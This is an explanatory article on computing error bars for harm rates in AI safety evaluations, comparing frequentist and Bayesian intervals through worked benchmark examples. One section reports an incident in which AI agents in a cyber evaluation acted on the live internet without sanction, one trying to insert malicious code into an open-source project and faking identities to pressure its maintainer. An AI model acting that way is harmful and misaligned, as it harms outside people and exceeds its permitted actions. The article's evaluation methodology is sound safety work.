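# Error bars for measured harm rates in AI safety evaluation: frequentist and Bayesian methods

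## What does an error bar on a measured harm rate say?

AI developers and government institutes run safety evaluations to find out how often a model behaves dangerously. In the simplest kind, evaluators give the model a set of prompts, label each response harmful or harmless, and report the percentage that are harmful. This percentage is based on a limited number of responses, so a second run would probably give a slightly different one. An error bar is a range around the percentage that indicates how far off it might be.

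Statisticians compute such ranges in two main ways. A frequentist judges a procedure by how often it would give a correct answer if repeated many times. A Bayesian puts a probability distribution over the unknown rate and updates it using the results. The two ranges mean different things, even though they are nearly the same for many evaluations.

### From prompts to a rate

According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, evaluators usually assemble prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, score the responses, compare the result with earlier models or a threshold, and publish it in a safety report. Some evaluations replace the single prompt with a task in which the model acts over many steps. The judge that labels the responses may be a person, a classifier or another language model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ran seven frontier models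 through the full set of prompts three times, graded the responses automatically and averaged the three runs. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30% of the prompts.

The harm rate is the probability that one trial ends in an outcome that the judge labels harmful. A trial is whatever the evaluators count as one observation, which may be a response, a prompt, a task run or a whole campaign of attacks. This choice can change the harm rate considerably. For one comparison, *CAREBench* counted a model as failing a prompt only if it failed in at least two of three runs. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt 30% of the time, its harm rate on that prompt is 30% when counted by response, 21.6% under the two-out-of-three rule, and 65.7% under a rule that counts any harmful response among three.

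Before doing any statistics, evaluators have to define their target quantity, which is the exact rate they mean to estimate, including the population of prompts, the settings and the scoring rule. Kaur argues that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so changing any of the last four alters the rate even when the model stays the same.

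The failure rate on a benchmark is also not the failure rate in deployment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats a benchmark failure rate as a conditional probability, the chance of failure given that a user sends the kind of request the benchmark tests. A model that fails on 1% of these requests fails once per thousand conversations if one conversation in ten contains such a request, and once per million if one in ten thousand does. An error bar on the 1% therefore doesn't give a range for the deployment rate unless we also know how common the requests are.

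### Twelve harmful responses in 400

Suppose evaluators draw 400 prompts at random from a very large pool and take one response to each, and the judge labels 12 of the responses harmful. The evaluators want to estimate the harm rate over the whole pool. An estimator is a rule for calculating that estimate from the test results. The obvious one divides the number of harmful responses by the total number of responses, which gives 12/400, or 3.0%.

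Most benchmarks are not drawn from such a pool. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) instead assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen superpopulation. Much depends on this assumption, but we accept it for now.

If the true rate were exactly 3% and the evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, with 400 fresh prompts each time, the number of harmful responses would vary. In about 95% of the repetitions it would be between 6 and 18, giving an estimated rate between 1.5% and 4.5%. The distribution of the estimate over these hypothetical repetitions is its sampling distribution.

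Two features of that distribution matter. One is where it centres. Bias is the gap between the estimator's average over repetitions and the target quantity, and simple division has none here: the estimates average out at 3%. A rule that adds one to the harmful count and two to the number of trials would give 13/402, or 3.23%, and at a true rate of 3% it would come out too high by about 0.23 percentage points on average. (The rule looks arbitrary, but it has a Bayesian origin, as will appear shortly.)

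The other feature is the spread. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and its square root is the standard error. Miller traces the variance to two sources: a fresh draw brings harder or easier prompts, and the model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gives an idea of how much prompts differ. With three responses to each prompt, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure at all, while several prompts failed all three times. When each prompt gets one response and a yes-or-no label, a single formula takes in both sources:

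standard error = √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / trials) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.0085

That is 0.85 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.0% ± 1.7 points, or about 1.3% to 4.7%. This normal-approximation interval is the most common kind of 95% confidence interval and the one Miller recommends.

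The percentage attached to a confidence interval refers to its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. In this example, if the true rate is 3%, the interval contains it when the number of harmful responses is from 7 to 20 and misses it otherwise. Counts in that range occur in 94.6% of repetitions, close to the nominal 95%. A proper 95% procedure must have at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but some popular intervals fall well short when harm is rare.

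The error bar on a published chart may not be a 95% interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that when AI companies plot error bars, they mostly plot one standard error either way, often with no label. For 12 harmful responses in 400, that bar would run from about 2.1% to 3.9%. Its coverage is only about 68%, but without a label readers can't distinguish it from a 95% interval.

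### The same 400 responses with a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the harm rate before the test results come in. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%. The uniform prior is also written Beta(1,1), because it belongs to the Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers.

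The data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result at each possible rate. The probability of exactly 12 harmful responses in 400 is 11.6% if the true rate is 3%, 1.6% if it is 5% and 0.06% if it is 1%. As a function of the rate θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ¹²(1 − θ)³⁸⁸.

To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every rate and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution for the harm rate after the results. Because a Beta prior has the same algebraic form as this likelihood, the analyst only has to add the harmful count to the prior's first parameter and the harmless count to its second.

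Beta(1, 1) → Beta(1 + 12, 1 + 388) = Beta(13, 389)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give this update in general form and recommend it for small evaluations. The posterior mean is 13/402, or 3.23%, the same as the odd-looking estimator above. A 95% credible interval is one that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of the curve gives an interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. It extends further above 3% than below because the posterior has a longer upper tail. A different prior would give a different interval from the same responses.

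### What the 95% refers to

The two statements that an evaluator can make about these 400 responses are as follows.

| | 95% confidence interval | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Result for 12 in 400 | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Meaning of the 95% | Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals from this procedure contain the true rate | Given the prior and these results, the probability that this rate lies in this interval is 95% |
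| Needs | A model of how the trials arose | The same model, and a prior |

The common error is to interpret the confidence interval as a credible interval and report a 95% probability that the harm rate lies between 1.3% and 4.7%. Those limits were calculated without a prior, and a probability for the harm rate requires one. With the uniform prior, the probability that the rate lies within those limits is about 93%, and a different prior would give a different probability. The long-run interpretation also depends on assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value if every assumption behind them were correct.

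In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937), who built the theory of confidence intervals, treats the unknown value as a fixed constant. He compares it to the thousandth decimal of π, which was unknown to him but not random. The limits vary from sample to sample, so one can speak of the probability that they will enclose the true value only before the sample is drawn. Neyman then asks whether, once a sample has given limits of 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them equals the stated level. His answer is "obviously in the negative." He says the practical statistician should instead assert that the value lies within the limits. A statistician who does this at the 99% level throughout a career will be right about 99% of the time, even if every problem is different.

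Neyman considered the Bayesian approach and rejected it for two reasons. Unknown quantities are rarely random, so a prior for them has no meaning in his theory, and when they are random, the prior is usually unknown. He still thought several theories of probability were legitimate, and he accepted that a theory like that of his contemporary Harold Jeffreys justifies a prior chosen without frequency data. The disagreement is about what the word "probability" may apply to, which test data cannot settle.

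When Neyman presented an early version of confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered aloud whether the confidence was a "confidence trick." People want to know the chance that the true value lies within the limits. The theory lets them conclude only that either it does or something improbable has happened. They need a prior to weigh those two possibilities, and the method was supposed to make priors unnecessary. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) quote the exchange in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. They think Bowley was right about the logic but missed Neyman's aim, which was to control the rate of errors and had nothing to do with belief.

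They also offer a deliberately silly procedure to show why the gap matters. It takes two observations of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every possible number if the first is larger, and an empty interval if not. The procedure is right exactly half the time, so it yields valid 50% confidence intervals. Yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value. The example establishes that a correct long-run percentage can be the wrong level of confidence to have in a particular result.

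*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) found that the misreading was common among psychology researchers and students at Dutch universities. Participants judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Among the researchers, 59% accepted that there was a 95% probability that the true mean lay between 0.1 and 0.4, as did 58% of first-year students who had never had a class on statistical inference. The researchers accepted 3.45 statements on average, slightly more than the 3 expected from random guessing, and only 3% rejected all six.

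The questionnaire had no correct statement to choose and no "don't know" box, so it's hard to tell a firm misconception from a guess. Even so, the respondents did poorly for people who use these intervals at work. A later review of such studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, also reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

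Arawjo, who wants AI companies to publish more intervals of either kind, calls the distinction between frequentist and Bayesian intervals largely irrelevant to practical decisions, because the two converge on large datasets. This seems fair for 12 harmful responses in 400, where the limits differ by at most half a percentage point, too little to base a deployment decision on. But when the harm rate is near zero, a large dataset is not enough, because the intervals converge as harmful outcomes accumulate, and a safety evaluation may well produce very few or none.

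### 520 prompts and no harmful output

AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and Kaur uses a test of that size as a running example. If a model produces no harmful outputs on all 520 requests, its estimated harm rate is 0/520, or 0%. The standard error is √(0 × 1 / 520), which is also zero, so the normal-approximation interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues point out this collapse and call it clearly wrong. Taken at face value, the error bars mean that the harm rate is known to within 1.7 points in the evaluation with 12 harmful responses and known exactly in the clean one. The zero-width interval excludes a true harm rate of one in a thousand, yet a model with that rate would produce no harmful output in 520 independent trials about 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59). With a million such requests a day, that model would give around a thousand harmful responses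 daily. The clean result does count against higher rates, since at a rate of 1% it would occur in only about one in 190 such evaluations.

The Bayesian update still works when all 520 responses are harmless. It turns the uniform prior into a Beta(1, 521) posterior, which is highest at zero and falls quickly, with some probability on every rate above zero. Without any harmful responses, though, it's much harder to tell how much of the posterior comes from the data and how much from the choice of a uniform prior.

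## What is being repeated when only one model is deployed?

The 95% in a confidence interval refers to repetitions of the evaluation that evaluators rarely carry out. A developer runs a benchmark once or a few times, reports a harm rate and deploys one model. The 95% has a definite meaning only if someone specifies what would change between repetitions and what would stay the same. This specification is partly a matter of choice. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that judging a method by its long-run frequencies involves choices, just as a Bayesian analysis does. Five things could change between repetitions of a typical safety evaluation.

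| What changes | How evaluators could redraw it | For one fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Send the same prompt again | Real and usually cheap |
| The prompts | Draw new ones from the same source | Real if there is a source, such as a log of user requests; imagined for most benchmarks |
| The judge's label | Ask a second person, or run the judging model again | Real |
| The tester | Hire another team to look for harmful behaviour | Possible but rare, and there is no list of testers to draw from |
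| The training run | Train again from a different random starting point | Possible but expensive, and it produces a different model |

The output is the clearest case of physical repetition. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt may therefore get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), the software always takes the most probable token, so a repeated prompt should get the same response. However, *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (Indeed, 2026) lists differences in hardware, batching and the behaviour of the provider's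 interface that can still change the output.

Retraining would show how much the harm rate varies between models made by the same training recipe. That matters to someone judging the recipe, but people who use the deployed model encounter only that one model. Retraining may not add much variation anyway. In *Ilan Strauss and Tim O’Reilly ask* (2025), another post on Gelman's blog, a researcher describes a systematic study of machine-learning benchmarks in which most of the variation came from the sampling of the test set, while different starting points accounted for only a small fraction of the uncertainty. That study was published in 2021 and wasn't about harm rates, so it's weak evidence here, but it suggests that the choice of prompts deserves close attention.

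### Two sources of variance

Miller supposes a superpopulation of prompts, which lets us talk about new draws even when no real pool exists. He does this because evaluators mostly want to measure an underlying skill rather than performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. In a safety evaluation, they want to measure an underlying tendency to comply with harmful requests.

He splits the score on each prompt into two parts. One is the average score the model would get on that prompt over endlessly many outputs, written x. When the judge only says harmful or harmless, x is the prompt's own harm probability. The other part is the chance deviation of the observed outputs from x, and its variance for a given prompt is σ². With n independent prompts and K outputs to each, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

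Var(estimate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the harm probability differs between prompts, and E[σ²] is the average variance among outputs to the same prompt. Taking more outputs per prompt shrinks only the E[σ²] term. Miller calls Var(x) immutable because it is a property of the superpopulation, and only using more prompts reduces its effect. Prompts written in related groups also need a clustered standard error.

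In his example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Taking two outputs per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of outputs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between outputs, unless the evaluators want to know about the model at temperature zero. If each prompt has a yes-or-no answer that takes a single token, this setting rounds every probability to 0 or 1. In the evenly spread example, the rounding triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it also moves the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. The evaluators would get a repeatable result, but for a different quantity from the one they set out to estimate.

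### The same results with two error bars

Suppose that 5% of the prompts in a superpopulation are dangerous, with a harm probability of 0.5 each, and that the other 95% have a harm probability of 0.001. Evaluators draw 200 prompts and take 50 outputs to each, or 10,000 outputs in total. The quantities in Miller's formula are:

harm rate = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.02595, or about 2.6%

Var(x) = 0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.001² − 0.02595² ≈ 0.01183

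E[σ²] = 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.01345

If the evaluators want the harm rate on only these 200 prompts, a repetition means new outputs to the same prompts, so Var(x) drops out. If they want the rate over the superpopulation, a repetition also means new prompts, so Var(x) stays in.

fixed set: √(0.01345 / 50 / 200) ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 points

superpopulation: √((0.01183 + 0.01345 / 50) / 200) ≈ 0.0078, or 0.78 points

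The second standard error is almost seven times the first. If the set contains the expected ten dangerous prompts, its harm rate is 2.6%. The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 2.4% to 2.8% for the fixed set and from about 1.1% to 4.1% for the superpopulation. The difference comes almost entirely from variation in how many dangerous prompts are drawn. It would not be unusual to draw seven or thirteen, which would give harm rates of 1.8% and 3.3%.

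Sampling more outputs per prompt would barely narrow the wider interval. With unlimited outputs for each of the 200 prompts, its standard error would fall from 0.78 to 0.77 points. With the same total of 10,000 outputs, but one for each of 10,000 different prompts, it would fall to 0.16.

Both intervals are correct for their own targets, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Problems arise when a developer publishes the narrow interval and readers mistake it for the wide one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a 2025 safety report on two of its models, gives intervals of the narrow kind. They come from a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws from the observed results with replacement and recalculates the score each time. OpenAI resampled the model's attempts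 at each problem but kept the set of problems fixed.

OpenAI acknowledges that this can underestimate the uncertainty in very small datasets, because it captures the randomness between attempts but not all the variation between problems. It adds that the intervals can be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, every resample also contains only failures, so that problem adds nothing to the interval's width. The clean AdvBench result had a zero-width interval for the same reason.

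OpenAI at least explains what it resampled. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Anthropic labels some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals and, if the latter, at what confidence level. "Within problems" suggests that the set of problems was fixed, but readers need some knowledge of statistics to see what the error bars leave out.

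### Repeating the prompts that a model refused

For AdvBench, an interval from 0% to 0% would be right only if the evaluators used greedy decoding, the software were fully deterministic, and the question were how often the model produced harmful output on these 520 prompts at that setting. Repeating the evaluation would then give exactly zero again. But people use models at higher temperatures, and they can resend a refused request. If a model refuses a request with probability 95% each time, someone who sends it 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

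Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, measured what greedy decoding can miss. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and told the model to begin each reply with a sentence agreeing to help. They counted replies that opened with a direct refusal as refusals and checked the rest by hand. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100.

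They then sampled up to 50 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1. They gave each prompt its own refusal probability with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1, because they expected the model to refuse a given prompt nearly always or hardly ever. From the 100 posteriors they calculated a distribution for the number of prompts that the model refuses with probability above 95%. The most probable number was 94. They also found at least one prompt that the model almost never refused.

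The drop from 98 to 94 is easy to overinterpret because the two figures measure different things. The first counts prompts the model refused on a single attempt, and the second counts prompts whose refusal probability is above a high threshold. A prompt with a 90% refusal probability could therefore be included in only the first count. Some of the gap also comes from the limited number of outputs. Under this prior, ten refusals in ten attempts leave only a 69% probability that the prompt is above the threshold, and fifty in fifty raise it to 98%. Even if the model had refused the 98 prompts on all fifty attempts, the expected count would have been just under 96. A uniform prior would give 93% instead of 98% after fifty refusals in fifty, enough to lower the count by several prompts.

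So the study is better evidence for the method than for the exact number. Fifty sampled outputs can distinguish a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time from one that it refuses 99% of the time, which a single greedy output can't do. The repetitions are also real, since anyone with access to the same model version and settings could send the requests another fifty times and compare the results.

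Longjohn and colleagues treated the judge as deterministic, so their intervals don't include variation from labelling. They also limited their conclusions to the benchmark's 100 prompts, which were not a random sample from a larger population.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

People write or select the prompts in a safety benchmark for a purpose. Does a superpopulation interval then mean anything?

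Even when an evaluation happens only once, frequentists can take the 95% to describe a long run of quite different problems. Neyman made this point in 1937 and again in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977). In the later paper, he reports often hearing at conferences that error rates have a frequency interpretation only if someone tests the same hypothesis many times. He calls the remark regrettable and attributes it to unfamiliarity with the central limit theorem. Researchers may even accept different error rates for different problems, and the overall share of errors will then be close to the average of those rates.

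Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, proves the same thing for confidence intervals. He regards this real long run as the gold standard, above the textbook version in which someone imagines repeating one experiment forever. He thinks Bayesians should accept it too. If a computer program's intervals had an average stated confidence of 90% but contained the truth only 70% of the time, the program would be misleading whether its methods were Bayesian or frequentist. A government institute that evaluated 200 different models and published a proper 95% interval for each could expect about 190 of the intervals to contain the true value, without testing any model twice.

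This deals with the complaint about uniqueness, but it doesn't supply any randomness. Each interval in the sequence must have 95% coverage in its own evaluation, which requires a chance mechanism. In Neyman's example of an isolated problem, a government wants a single average over all the farms in the country on a single date, and it surveys a random sample of them. Nobody will repeat the survey, but the random selection of farms provides the chance mechanism. If officials had picked farms that looked interesting, the same formula would still have produced an interval, but with no guarantee about its coverage.

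Neyman also examined an experiment that apparently wasn't randomised as its organisers said. In Whitetop, a five-year American experiment in seeding clouds from aircraft, days were supposed to be randomly assigned to seeding or no seeding. About 20% less rain fell on seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. But Neyman's group found that less rain had also fallen in the ten hours before seeding began on those days, in areas 90 to 180 miles from the target. He concluded that the randomisation must have been flawed. Crews may have stayed on the ground in stormy weather on days assigned to seeding, though he admits nobody knows. He advised whoever pays for an experiment to audit the randomisation or, better still, monitor it. The case concerns assigning treatments rather than sampling prompts, but it shows how a statistically significant result can depend on a random draw that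 didn't happen as described.

For a curated benchmark, the fixed-set interval relies on random sampling of outputs, which the software does perform. The superpopulation interval also assumes that the prompts were drawn at random, which they were not. It can still be useful as a rough indication of how much the result depends on the particular prompts, and ignoring that variation would be worse. But its 95% coverage depends on a model of where the prompts came from, and that model can't be checked against an actual draw.

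The superpopulation is also hard to specify because of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class we put it in. Suppose that 40 of the 200 prompts in the worked example are about hacking, and that these include all ten dangerous ones. The harm rate is then 12.6% for hacking prompts, 0.1% for the others and 2.6% for the whole set. If the benchmark's designers had made 80 of the 200 prompts about hacking, the overall rate would have been about twice as high for the same model. "Prompts like these" means prompts in the proportions that the designers happened to choose, and real users may send prompts in quite different proportions.

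This is harder when the decision is about one model. A developer wants to know how far to trust this particular interval, and a long-run percentage can be a poor guide to that, as the silly 50% procedure showed. Berger gives a similar example of a procedure that is correct in 75% of repetitions, although the data always show whether the right figure for that repetition is 100% or 50%.

Berger proposes calculating coverage only among repetitions that resemble the observed data, though he adds that a good measure of resemblance is generally very difficult to find. For a safety evaluation that found no harmful outputs, this could mean calculating how often the interval contains the true harm rate among evaluations that also found none. That depends on how many of the tested models really are safe, so the calculation in effect requires a prior.

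*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once helps mitigate the reference class problem, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. This approach would therefore help an institute with a long record of evaluations more than a developer with one launch to approve.

### What a Bayesian model assumes instead

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that interpretations of probability other than frequentism have their own versions of the reference-class problem, including the subjective interpretation many Bayesians rely on. The problem is usually treated as an objection to frequentism, often a fatal one. Bayesians evaluating a model face their version when they choose which results to treat alike.

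A Bayesian doesn't need an imagined series of evaluations, but still needs an assumption that connects the tested prompts to the untested ones. This is usually exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the results carries no information. If one of three responses is harmful, the analyst must consider the first, second and third equally likely to be the harmful one.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this assumption has a surprisingly strong consequence. If an analyst regards a yes-or-no series as exchangeable however long it becomes, the probabilities must have the same form as if someone had drawn one harm rate θ from a prior p(θ) and then run independent trials at that rate:

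P(a particular sequence with k harmful results in n) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

The analysis of 12 harmful responses in 400 used this form, with a uniform prior for the harm rate θ. The analyst only has to see no relevant difference between the trials, and doesn't have to believe that the rate itself was drawn at random.

Treating tests as exchangeable is sometimes reasonable. Berger mentions genetic studies that test huge numbers of genes for a link to a disease, where researchers often know little about any particular gene. Evaluators know more about their prompts. They can see which ones ask about hacking, which use a known trick to get round a refusal, and which outputs answer the same prompt.

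A Bayesian analysis that ignores how outputs are grouped by prompt can be just as overconfident as a frequentist one. The evaluation with 200 prompts would produce about 260 harmful outputs in 10,000. An analyst who treated all 10,000 as exchangeable, with a uniform prior, would get a posterior standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, about a fifth of the correct 0.78 for the superpopulation. The analyst could detect this error from the results, since about 250 of the 260 harmful outputs would come from ten prompts.

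A more careful model treats the outputs to one prompt as exchangeable with each other, and the prompts as exchangeable with other prompts. Each prompt then has its own harm probability, drawn from a shared distribution. This distribution is the Bayesian counterpart of Miller's superpopulation, and it lets us use the tested prompts to learn about the rest. Longjohn and colleagues instead gave every prompt a separate prior with fixed parameters, so in their model, even after 100 consistently refused requests, the expected refusal probability for a 101st would still be the prior mean of 50%. They mention possible extensions that would share information between similar prompts or model the selection of prompts.

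Adding a shared distribution would give a more sensible prediction for prompt 101, provided that prompt is exchangeable with the first hundred. The test results can't establish this because they include no data on untested prompts. If the benchmark's designers chose the hundred prompts because they were unusually blatant, the model may well refuse them more reliably than the subtler requests the designers left out. Both the credible interval and the superpopulation confidence interval would then be centred on too low a harm rate.

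## Do the intervals in use contain the true rate as often as they claim?

Even when evaluators have settled what counts as a repetition, and the trials are independent and share one harm rate, they still have to choose a formula for the interval. Some of the most popular formulas produce intervals that contain the true rate less often than their stated coverage. For a simple count of harmful outcomes, evaluators can calculate the actual coverage of any formula exactly.

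### Ten agent runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

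AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. One run can contain several actions, and AISI says that the 19 clustered into a few connected behaviours, so 19/122 isn't a harm rate. The agent took at least one unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, so the harm rate with each run as one trial is 8.2%.

Even that figure is pooled across seven models and isn't the rate for any one of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Only one GPT-5.6 Sol run was affected, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5 runs. The rates are therefore 9/43 (20.9%) for Mythos 5, 1/35 (2.9%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0/44 for the other five models together. A different mix of models would have produced a different pooled rate. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

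AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. We can still use the count to compare formulas if we treat it, for now, as coming from 122 independent runs of a single system.

### Five ways to draw the interval

Let k be the number of harmful outcomes, n the number of trials, p̂ = k/n the estimated rate and z = 1.96.

The **normal-approximation interval**, which statisticians also call the Wald interval, is

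p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 10 in 122, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 3.3% to 13.1%. The formula calculates the standard error from the estimated rate, as if it were the true rate. When the estimate is too low, the standard error is also too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow.

The **percentile bootstrap** resamples the observed results thousands of times, recalculates the rate each time, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates as the interval's limits. Simulation is unnecessary for yes-or-no results, because the number of harmful outcomes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p̂. For the AISI count, the percentiles are 5 and 16 affected runs, or 4.1% to 13.1%. A simulation might give a lower limit of 3.3%, because 2.47% of resamples have four or fewer affected runs, just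 under the 2.5% cutoff. The bootstrap also treats the estimated rate as the true rate, so its interval too has zero width when no harmful outcomes are observed.

The **Wilson interval** avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate rate θ. It keeps every θ that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the estimate:

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the limits:

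[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the AISI count, this gives an interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the standard error is 3.2 points if the true rate is 14.4% and 1.9 points if it is 4.5%.

The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more harmful outcomes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. In this example, the interval is 4.0% to 14.6%, because ten or more affected runs would occur in 2.5% of repetitions if the true rate were 4.0%, and ten or fewer would occur in 2.5% of repetitions if it were 14.6%.

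A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The upper limit can fall below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under 2.5%. Together, such counts have a probability under 2.5%, and the same reasoning applies to the lower limit. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) says the method is often regarded as the "gold standard" but describes it as overly conservative unless n is quite large.

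The **Beta-posterior interval** is the Bayesian one. Here it uses a uniform prior, which gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) posterior, and leaves 2.5% of the posterior in each tail. For the AISI count, the posterior is Beta(11, 113) and the interval is 4.5% to 14.4%, which matches Wilson's to a tenth of a percentage point.

| Method | Interval for 10 in 122 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 3.3% to 13.1% |
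| Percentile bootstrap | 4.1% to 13.1% |
| Wilson | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from Beta distributions. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), which counts one fewer harmful outcome than the uniform-prior posterior. The upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which counts one fewer harmless outcome. As a result, the interval extends further than the Bayesian one at both ends.

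*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes Agresti and Coull's shortcut for hand calculation, which adds two harmful and two harmless outcomes to the data and then uses the normal approximation. For the AISI count, this gives 4.4% to 14.6%, close to the Wilson interval.

The intervals from these methods differ by at most 1.5 percentage points at either end. Separating the models matters far more, since the Wilson interval for Mythos 5 alone is 11.4% to 35.2%. The choice of formula becomes important when there are fewer trials or harm is rarer.

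### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They measured accuracy rather than harm, but their results for 95% accuracy also apply to a 5% harm rate, because all five methods treat successes and failures symmetrically.

They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, and the standard errors of the measured coverage were about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

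The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals both contained the true rate less often than they claimed. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should have. With small samples, these intervals were too short to reach their stated coverage, yet wider than better methods needed to be for the same actual coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even with very few questions, while Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

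Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the normal-approximation interval for the difference in their rates again covers the true difference far too rarely in small samples. If both models answer the same questions, evaluators can estimate the difference more precisely by analysing it question by question, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models and its difficulty partly cancels out. To simulate this second case, they drew the two success rates uniformly, drew a correlation that was usually positive, and used these to generate pairs of answers.

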